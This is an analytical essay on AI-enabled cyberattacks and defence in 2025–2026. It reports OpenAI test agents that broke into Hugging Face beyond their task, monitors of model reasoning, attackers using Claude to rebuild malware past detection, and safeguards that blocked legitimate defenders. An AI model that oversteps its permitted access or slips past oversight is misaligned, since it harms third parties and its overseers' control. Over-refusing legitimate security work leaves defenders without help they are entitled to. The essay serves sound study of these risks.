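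Google's November report describes a system that the company's researchers named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system uses several AI agents to compare widely used software before and after a patch. When a fix appears, the agents work out which flaw it removes, write an exploit and launch it. The system depends on the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation. Xiao and colleagues had tested almost the same procedure with Claude Mythos Preview in a laboratory.

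Google's researchers found Russian comments in the code, so they think the attackers speak Russian, but they did not name a group or a government. Data on a server the attackers had used pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The other files included scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder keep control of a web server. One script also erased webshells left by rival attackers.

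The system ran "without a person" only once an attack had begun. People had to build it, and one of its files tells the user where to enter the API keys. Still, the operators no longer had to write an exploit or issue commands for each break-in, so they could attack many more sites with the same staff. The system leaves a lot of traces, which gives defenders a chance to notice it if they are watching, but a small French publisher with no security staff probably isn't.

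Many automatically written exploits also fail. On October 21, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them. But an attacker who can try exploits automatically loses little when one fails.

Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. If zero-days occurred independently at a rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur only about once in 400 months. But they aren't independent, because a single campaign often uses several. The count also includes zero-days that attackers developed without AI. August was an unusually bad month, but the count alone doesn't show that AI was the cause.

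### Anthropic's cases of 2025

Anthropic can usually tell from its own records that attackers used Claude, so it has less need for clues from writing style. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), Claude chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransom, and worded the demands to put psychological pressure on each victim.

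In the same report, Anthropic called its safeguards "generally effective". That could be true even though this criminal evaded them, but Anthropic can't show it by describing only the cases that got through. It would also have to report how many similar attempts the safeguards stopped.

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, and said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. It said Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. The attackers got into a few of the organizations.

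*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later reported that the attackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many hacking tools, and connected it to open-source programs for testing security. Claude could then run commands and decide what to try next, instead of only suggesting commands to a person.

If the 80 to 90 percent refers to working time, the same number of people could run five to ten times as many campaigns, as long as nothing else limited them. One limit was that the attackers had to check Claude's results. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Checking for these errors gets no faster when Claude does more of the other work.

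Several security researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders use to search their own systems for the same intruder. Dan Tentler did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than anyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get open-source models regulated. Anthropic corrected one error within a day or so. It had first written that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands in all, often several per second.

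Beaumont's complaint about the lack of indicators was the most useful, because indicators would have let outsiders test the story and protect themselves. LeCun's charge is about Anthropic's motive and doesn't settle whether the attack happened. Tentler's doubt looks weaker now that AISI has watched models break into a carefully designed network without human help.

Guru and colleagues partly agree with the critics, because they find nothing unusual in the attackers' techniques. The attackers used 30 techniques from a standard catalog of hacking methods, about as many as each of dozens of attackers whom Anthropic considers only a medium risk. They think the new element was how the attackers had Claude link the techniques into one operation. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic also partly met Beaumont's demand by naming the malware in a Russian espionage case and adding indicators of compromise.

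### Anthropic's cases of 2026

The Russian case is probably the strongest published evidence that AI can take away an advantage defenders used to rely on. Spies often write their own malware, and once security companies learn to recognize it, the spies have to write more, which takes time. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, change and rebuild it until it got past them.

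Anthropic concludes that attackers can now get around detection faster than defenders can improve it, "at least in theory". The qualification is necessary because an intruder who rebuilds a file to get it past tools that scan for known files still has to read mailboxes and copy data. A tool that monitors behavior could detect that activity whichever version of the malware the intruder uses.

Anthropic was also cautious in its attribution, writing that its findings were "consistent with public reporting" linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that works for Russian intelligence. The evidence included a Russian-speaking operator and targets of likely interest to Russia, such as Ukrainian officials and makers of drone parts.

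The attackers had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to malware. Microsoft published its own report on this method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did. The two companies have different kinds of records, so their reports together are much better evidence for this part of the case than either report alone.

Anthropic's other main case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Another collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly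 three hours.

Patching would not have stopped most of this, because a stolen key works on fully updated software. Anthropic wrote that although many commentators focus on AI writing exploits, the danger is greater across the other steps of an attack. This weakens the companies' main argument for defenders, which rests on finding and fixing flaws. If attackers gain most from sorting stolen data and trying stolen keys, they would keep much of their advantage even if Project Glasswing worked perfectly.

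All the cyber cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly limit how much those models can help attackers. But few attackers could have tried Mythos, because it was available only to selected partners. The cases therefore show what attackers can do with Anthropic's weaker models.

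### One case, two conclusions

The companies often present the same case as proof that attackers are gaining and, because they caught it, that defenders can cope. When Google announced the AI-developed zero-day, it described the attackers' progress and then mentioned Big Sleep and CodeMender, its own agents for finding and fixing flaws. It concluded in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that "Our efforts prove AI can also be a powerful tool for defenders." But Google's researchers found the zero-day by analyzing exploits from the criminals' campaign and did not credit either agent, so the case adds nothing to Big Sleep's real record of finding flaws.

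In November 2026, Google published a post called *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) alongside its report on exploit_agent. In the post's description, Google invites readers to see how its product Google AI Threat Defense uses Gemini against such attacks. Companies use the phrase "force multiplier" for both attack and defense. Google's researchers called AI models "expert-level force multipliers" for attackers, while Mandiant called AI a "force multiplier for defense". Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, quotes OpenAI using the phrase for its own investigators.

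Both conclusions could be true, but a single case isn't enough evidence for either. To show that AI helped attackers, a company has to estimate what they would have done without it. Anthropic calls the difference "uplift" and looks for it in an attack's speed, scale and depth. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. The estimate is most convincing where the older method is well known, as with spies who had to rebuild their malware by hand. It is less convincing for the zero-day, because criminals have bought and found zero-days for decades.

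The conclusion that defenders can cope depends on when they caught the attack.

| Case | What the attackers had done before the company stopped or reported it |
|---|---|
| Extortion, August 2025 | Stolen data and demanded ransoms |
| Chinese espionage, November 2025 | Broken into a few of about 30 targets |
| Zero-day, May 2026 | Planned a mass attack; no known victims |
| Credential theft, September 2026 | Taken thousands of credentials |
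| Russian espionage, September 2026 | Copied mail from at least eight organizations and more than 300,000 national identity records |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, September 2026 | Stolen over a terabyte from one technology provider and data from many other companies |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Collected data from victims |

Only the zero-day case ended before any known harm. In the others, the companies' work may have limited the damage or protected later victims, but the first victims' defenses had already failed. "Disrupted" often means that a company closed the attackers' accounts, and attackers can open new ones, steal someone's API key or switch to another model.

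The AI companies also caught many of these attackers by reading their requests to the model, which ordinary defenders, such as hospitals, cannot do. This helps defenders as a whole as long as attackers depend on models run by companies that look for misuse. The advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve, because an attacker willing to use a model a few months behind the best can keep every prompt private.

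### What a rising count can mean

Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Other defenders learn more from new methods than from routine scams, but a selection like this can't show how common highly automated attacks are in general. Anthropic says that a majority of the operations it describes used AI to carry out or direct the attack. This could be true even if most attackers still use AI to write emails.

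The companies probably catch careless attackers more often, too. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates left his own server's address exposed and uploaded something to a public website from inside a victim's network. Anthropic takes the ShinyHunters cases as evidence that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and CyberScoop summarized Anthropic's report as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. The cases show that some careless people can now do great damage, but not what share of attacks such people carry out, because skilled attackers who leave fewer traces are less likely to appear in a report.

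Guru and colleagues offer the best figures on change over time. They scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for risk, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

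They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic had about one higher-risk account for every two low-risk ones in the first half, and about 1.3 for every one in the second. If attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk accounts, compared with low-risk ones. This is a large improvement for half a year, so attackers probably did change. But such an improvement is not impossible, because the 832 accounts are only those about which Anthropic had enough detail, and an attacker who has Claude carry out a long operation leaves more detail than one who asks for a single script.

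Guru and colleagues also say that more attackers are using AI. This is very likely true, since more people are using AI in general, but a chosen subset of banned accounts cannot establish it.

In their more detailed figures, most attackers still seemed cautious about giving AI control. Two-thirds of them (560 of 832) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network (lateral movement). The median attacker used it for 16 techniques in each half of the year. The period ended in March 2026, before Google reported either the six-hour credential theft or exploit_agent, so these proportions may have changed a good deal since.

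The companies could estimate how many operations they miss by comparing their lists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google detects 40 operations in a year, Microsoft detects 50, and 10 appear on both lists. Google has then detected a fifth of the operations Microsoft detected. If Google also detects a fifth of all operations, there were about 200, and the two companies together missed about 120. The estimate would be too low if the companies had tipped each other off, and too high if they tend to see different kinds of attackers. They already share intelligence about individual cases, and their findings sometimes overlap, as with the hotel Wi-Fi operation. Publishing only the number of shared cases each year would give outsiders a rough idea of how many operations go undetected, without exposing any victim or method.

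## Breaches and discoveries by the companies' own models

In all the misuse cases, a person had decided to attack, but in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company during a test although nobody had told them to. By December, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects much of the internet. After each event, the companies told defenders to hurry.

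### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the collection of 898 old flaws, to measure how well several models could write exploits. It had turned off safeguards that its released products have, to see the most the models could do. Some of the agents searched the internet for the answers. Starting on July 10, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few days they took control of parts of its systems, collected passwords and keys, and obtained some private data.

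According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the break-in. The break-in did not improve its score. Most of the agents already had the right answers, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading program would also check how they had got them.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. Such changes could have been much worse than the theft, because other organizations download and run those models.

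OpenAI's account of the incident became less flattering over time. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true, but the alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the breach. A week later, OpenAI added that its models had used login details exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face breach.

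In August, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI thought it had solved the problem after an outage on July 4, but the agents were back within days. The company's full account, published on August 26, says one of its teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, about seven weeks before the alert. OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

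These dates are useful because this attack met two real defenders, while AISI's practice networks had none. Hugging Face detected the intruders and announced the breach within six days of the first break-in. OpenAI, which has some of the best AI in the world, took much longer to understand what its own agents were doing. The agents did leave signs, as the intruder's dilemma predicts. But the people at OpenAI who saw the first signs did not handle the July outage, and the leaders who handled it did not know what those signs meant.

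Hugging Face responded to the breach without OpenAI's models, using a Chinese model running on its own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). That model was probably weaker than the attacking one, so a defender does not always need the better AI to stop an intruder. But Hugging Face knows far more about AI than most companies do, and the agents had already taken credentials by the time it stopped them.

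### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI wrote in July that AISI had already shown models carrying out long attacks on practice networks, and that the incident implied such abilities "do apply in real-world settings". The models had found new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. Brockman admitted soon afterwards that the company had underestimated them.

The tests may have been misleading partly because they score each attempt separately. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed AISI's Zero Energy range, but it took part in the break-in at a real company. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but it says they pooled their discoveries and achieved far more than any one of them could have. They also used an unusually large amount of computing power, which most criminals would have to pay for or steal.

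By late August OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. It wrote that defenders will have to prepare for attackers with AI that work faster, on a larger scale and "with better coordination than human attackers". OpenAI did not say whether defenders would keep up.

OpenAI encouraged defenders to apply for trusted access to its models and use them to find weaknesses before attackers do. This may well be good advice, but it also promotes OpenAI's products, and the incident does little to support it, because Hugging Face joined the program only after containing the attack.

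One of OpenAI's mistakes was to run these tests without the AI systems that normally check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Ordinary defenders could not use this method, because they can't read an attacking model's reasoning or the attacker's prompts.

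OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Delays like these are expensive, so they are better evidence that OpenAI was worried than the phrase "warning shot" is. But it was mainly worried about controlling its own models.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the break-in proved "a point we've long believed", that AI safety requires openness and broad access to AI for every defender. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It is consistent with all of these views.

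### What one break-in can show

The evidence that the break-in happened is unusually good. Both companies had records of it, and it received more outside scrutiny than misuse reports usually do. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings, and two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behavior.

So there is little doubt that AI agents can break into a technology company without a person directing them. Estimating how often they would succeed requires counting failed attempts as well as successful ones. If the agents had tried three companies and got into one, most companies should be alarmed, but one break-in among 300 would suggest that most defenses held.

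The circumstances of the July incident were also unusual. ExploitGym contains 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among them. The agents kept trying riskier methods on problems that may have had no solution. In later tests, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a released product would do this by accident, but better evidence of what someone could do on purpose with a similar model and no safeguards.

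The incident also cannot show which side gains more from AI. The agents used previously unknown flaws at Hugging Face and in another company's software that OpenAI was running. The defenders might have found and fixed those flaws if they had searched the same systems with the same model a month earlier, but nobody tested this.

### When the mathematics is the flaw

Encryption is a harder case for defenders. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, works because multiplying two numbers is easy but working backward from the product is hard. A user secretly picks two prime numbers, say 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, along with another number, 3. Anyone can encrypt the message 2 by computing 2³ = 8. To decrypt it, the user raises 8 to a secret power, 27, and divides by 55, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

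The secret power comes from the two primes. Subtracting 1 from each and multiplying the results gives 4 × 10 = 40. The secret power can be 27 because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. So anyone who can split 55 into 5 and 11 can calculate the 27. Real keys use products hundreds of digits long.

Anyone who finds a practical way to factor products of that size can calculate the private key "even when the implementation is otherwise correct", as *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) puts it. Because the code has no fault to patch, defenders have to replace the cryptographic method.

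AI companies announced four findings about cryptography in the second half of 2026, and they differ greatly in how much danger they pose.

| Date | What AI found | Who is at risk now | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | A weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature method | Nobody; HAWK was still a candidate | The designers withdrew it |
| November | Cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA | Anyone still using such short keys | Longer keys, long available |
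| About December 1 | Weaker mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Nobody yet | None needed so far |
| December 5 | Undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Unknown | Post-quantum standards |

The strongest example in defenders' favor is HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which the US standards agency, NIST, was evaluating. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry. The attack reduced the work of recovering a key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Outsiders could confirm this by running the attack.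 Nobody had to replace HAWK, because nobody was relying on it yet.

### Google DeepMind and the short RSA keys

Google DeepMind's findings in November concerned old 1,024-bit RSA keys. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. Two AI agents repeated a known attack that forges a signature without recovering the key. They cut the computing work from 1,380 years on a single processor core to 391 years. By using up to 300,000 cores, they finished in under four days, compared with the five months another team had needed.

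Most of the gain came from better code and organization, with little new mathematics. The attack also requires the victim's signing service to answer about four billion requests of the attacker's choosing. At 1,000 requests a second, that would take 46 days, so an alert defender would have plenty of time to notice. DeepMind attacked only a software imitation of such a service.

A second DeepMind paper proposes a cheaper way to break many keys. The preparation would cost about as much as breaking one key does now, and each key would then cost about a thirtieth of that. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the present cost of breaking one key at about $30 million. At that price, breaking 100 keys would cost about $130 million instead of $3 billion, and keys worth only a few million dollars to an attacker would become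 worth breaking. But nobody has yet implemented the method, and the saving comes from a mathematical model.

Kovacs (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against these attacks. NIST has long advised against making new signatures with 1024-bit keys, and DeepMind's results don't threaten defenders who followed that advice.

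### The undisclosed weaknesses

The December 5 announcement is harder to judge because Anthropic and OpenAI withheld nearly everything about it. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected methods or said whether the findings break or only weaken them.

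Outsiders have had to guess at the extent of the problem, and Tsai (2026) collected several of their early reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of methods in use today. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had not received that briefing, thought the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed, while RSA might remain adequate for a while. British officials confirmed that the discovery exists and saw no immediate threat.

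The companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public", and US agencies wrote that recent advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither statement rules out an attack on a few very valuable targets by someone who has made the same discovery.

### Why replacement takes years

Mozilla could fix Firefox within weeks because it owned the code, but no one owns all the browsers, bank cards, cars and factory controllers that use a common encryption method. Two machines can switch to a new method only when both support it. In its advisory of December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told organizations to begin by listing where they use the affected kind of cryptography, and to decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update.

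Moving to quantum-resistant encryption takes years, even for organizations that hurry. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Google aims for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027, but they are young companies with modern systems. Even a one-year lead over attackers would run out long before the federal agencies finished.

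Encryption has a further problem that ordinary software flaws do not. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. Installing a new method protects future messages but does nothing for the copies that attackers already hold. A message sent just before the switch is at risk if

years until the switch + years the message must stay secret > years until an attacker can break the old method

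If an agency switches in 2030 and its files must stay secret for ten years, the old method has to hold until 2040. Signatures are easier to protect, because a forged one becomes useless once computers stop accepting the old method.

### What the optimists can point to

This could still have gone worse for defenders. The companies that found the weaknesses reported them to the US government and restricted access to the details. A criminal group or a spy agency would have kept the weaknesses secret and used them. The post-quantum replacement also already existed.

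Cryptographers had made this argument before the December announcement. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already changing its methods and could test the new ones before relying on them. HAWK fits this argument. Green said it would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers depend on.

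The December case fits it less well, because the weaknesses are in methods already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that these weaknesses "have always existed", so someone else may have found them earlier without telling anyone. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an interest in continuing that research, but each found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument. The public hears about weaknesses mostly from people who choose to report them, so this case cannot show whether defenders usually find them first.

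There is also some doubt about the replacement. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's main post-quantum standards. The attack is not practical, and the NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, but Anthropic said it was now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. The undisclosed findings are separate from these results, so the joint statement is correct that they do not affect the new standards. But a reader who saw only that statement might easily think that AI had found nothing against the new standards.

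If a later model does break them, organizations that have just finished the switch will have to switch again. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor therefore recommends "crypto-agility", which means knowing where an organization uses cryptography and being able to replace it without disrupting the business. He expects this to be hardest for critical infrastructure and for organizations short of money or staff.

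## Whether to restrict or widen access to the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI have limited the details of the cryptographic weaknesses to a small group. They also decide who may use each new model's hacking capabilities. These decisions are evidence of what the companies believe. A company that was sure AI favors defenders under any conditions would have little reason to restrict a model, because it could sell the model to everyone and expect defenders to gain more than attackers.

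Neither company has done that with its strongest models. But fear of attackers was not always the only reason, so the reasons for each decision need checking before it counts as evidence.

### Anthropic's widening circle

Project Glasswing started on April 7, 2026, with 12 named organizations, including Anthropic, and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to first develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

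On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program. The new members came from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

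In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other AI developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The two decisions are compatible because Anthropic could block cyber work broadly, even though it could not yet reliably tell defenders from attackers. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocked some high-risk cybersecurity requests and sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might be rerouted too.

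Anthropic therefore began checking users as well as their requests. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, October 6, 2026) introduced three levels of access for vetted users. The rules below come from the program's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
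| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, developing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for that tier. Anthropic alone can decide to withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

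### Cost, government orders and sales

Some people doubted that safety was the real reason for the restrictions. In late May, swelljoe (2026) suspected in *Will It Mythos?* that Mythos Preview was too expensive to offer widely while Anthropic was short of computing capacity. These constraints may have contributed to the restrictions in April. But Anthropic released Fable 5 ten days after the post appeared, and it has since cut its prices. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version at $8 and $40. Anthropic still sells that version only to vetted users, so the cost of running it probably isn't the main reason for the restrictions now.

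The US government imposed some of the limits. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline within days of unveiling them. Two weeks later, O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request, but objected to making such a process "the long-term default". The June restrictions are therefore evidence of the government's fears, but provide little evidence of the companies' own views.

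The companies also have a commercial reason to be selective. Axios points out that limited access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Because of this motive, the restrictions are weaker evidence of fear than withholding the models from everyone would be.

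### OpenAI's case against a short list

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity automatically and then get fewer refusals from its models. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI extended the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to base access on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. But it initially gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of its model, only to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers.

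The access levels mostly change how much a model will help. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which someone asks for an exploit of a published flaw to check that a fix works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that looks for vulnerable versions. The same model with trusted access writes the exploit but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking the live site and tries it on a vulnerable test service. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be significantly more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

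In August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for work that includes exploits and authorized break-ins. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as bypassing logins or combining flaws into an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent of these requests for ordinary users and 2 percent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, complied with 95 percent. Blue, OpenAI's widest tier for defenders, therefore gives them very little help with attacks.

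OpenAI's program has also become narrower for its newest models. By November, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only to customers in Daybreak Red, which individuals could not apply for. Organizations in Red needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI was working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers. One factor in its reviews is an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This requires OpenAI to judge who matters most, which in April it had hoped to avoid.

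### What people can use now

Anyone can now use Claude Fable 5.2, and paying customers can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but both have safeguards on cyber work. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, though people can still review code and patch known flaws. Selling these models to the public shows that the companies trust their safeguards, but not that they expect defenders to have the advantage if everyone gets the models' full abilities.

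Anthropic and OpenAI have partly swapped positions on access since April, when OpenAI argued for including individuals and Anthropic limited access to a short list. An independent researcher or a volunteer maintainer can now apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 and use it to analyze malware or confirm vulnerabilities. OpenAI offers the same person reduced refusals only on older or smaller models, such as GPT-6 Sol. Trade press accounts such as Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* contrasted OpenAI's wider access with Anthropic's tighter control, which was accurate that spring but is now out of date.

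Google and Microsoft take part in Anthropic's programs as both users and sellers. They were among the first Glasswing partners, and their cloud customers can apply for all three of Anthropic's tiers. Those applications go to Anthropic, so neither cloud company decides who counts as a defender for these models. Both companies signed the August letter calling for wider access.

### What narrow and wide access each protect

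The best argument for a short list is that a few organizations maintain software that almost everyone uses. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a hospital that installs the fix benefits without using Mythos. About 200 well-chosen partners can therefore protect far more people than 200 random organizations could.

But those partners can't fix problems specific to the hospital, such as a forgotten server or a badly configured login page. Brockman's website had problems of this kind, and he needed a model that could look at his own settings. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and people would need such tools, about a thousand times the number then in Glasswing.

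Wider access makes misuse more likely, even if almost every defender is honest and careful. Suppose, to use an invented number, that one approved organization in a thousand loses control of its access each year, through a stolen account or a dishonest employee. With 200 organizations, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. With 5,000, it is more than 99 percent. A company that gives thousands of defenders access should therefore expect some attackers to get access too, and has to limit how much harm they can do before they are cut off.

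Both companies have tightened security for this reason. OpenAI requires a physical security key for individual accounts. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and plans to stop accepting long-lived keys for the Defense tier on December 15. The criminals described in Anthropic's September misuse report had used a stolen key for about three weeks. These rules would probably have shortened that attack, but following them takes time and some expertise, which excludes some of the small organizations that wider access is supposed to reach.

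Companies can also share a model's results without giving users direct access to it. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 through Claude Security to scan their code and suggest patches, but they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic is working with security companies to build similar products because it thinks a model is riskiest when a malicious user can steer it directly. This approach is sensible, but a precise description of a flaw also helps attackers, some of whom could use a different model to turn it into an exploit.

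OpenAI similarly wrote in its April plan that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run such models themselves, and proposed to reach them through security companies and government-supported programs. It has since offered $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. The offer is large, but it subsidizes OpenAI's own product and could win the company long-term customers.

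Another problem with selective access is that an AI company can help one security company offer a better product than its competitors by approving its application first. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first Glasswing partners, while many smaller rivals had to wait. OpenAI's objective criteria would reduce this power more than Anthropic's original list did, but only if OpenAI also applied them to its strongest models.

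### Defenders whom the safeguards blocked

Hugging Face made the most damaging complaint. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face tried to use American models to analyze the attack. This required submitting the attackers' real commands and code, which the models' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish responding to an attack from launching one. "The attacker was bound by no usage policy," the company wrote, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead.
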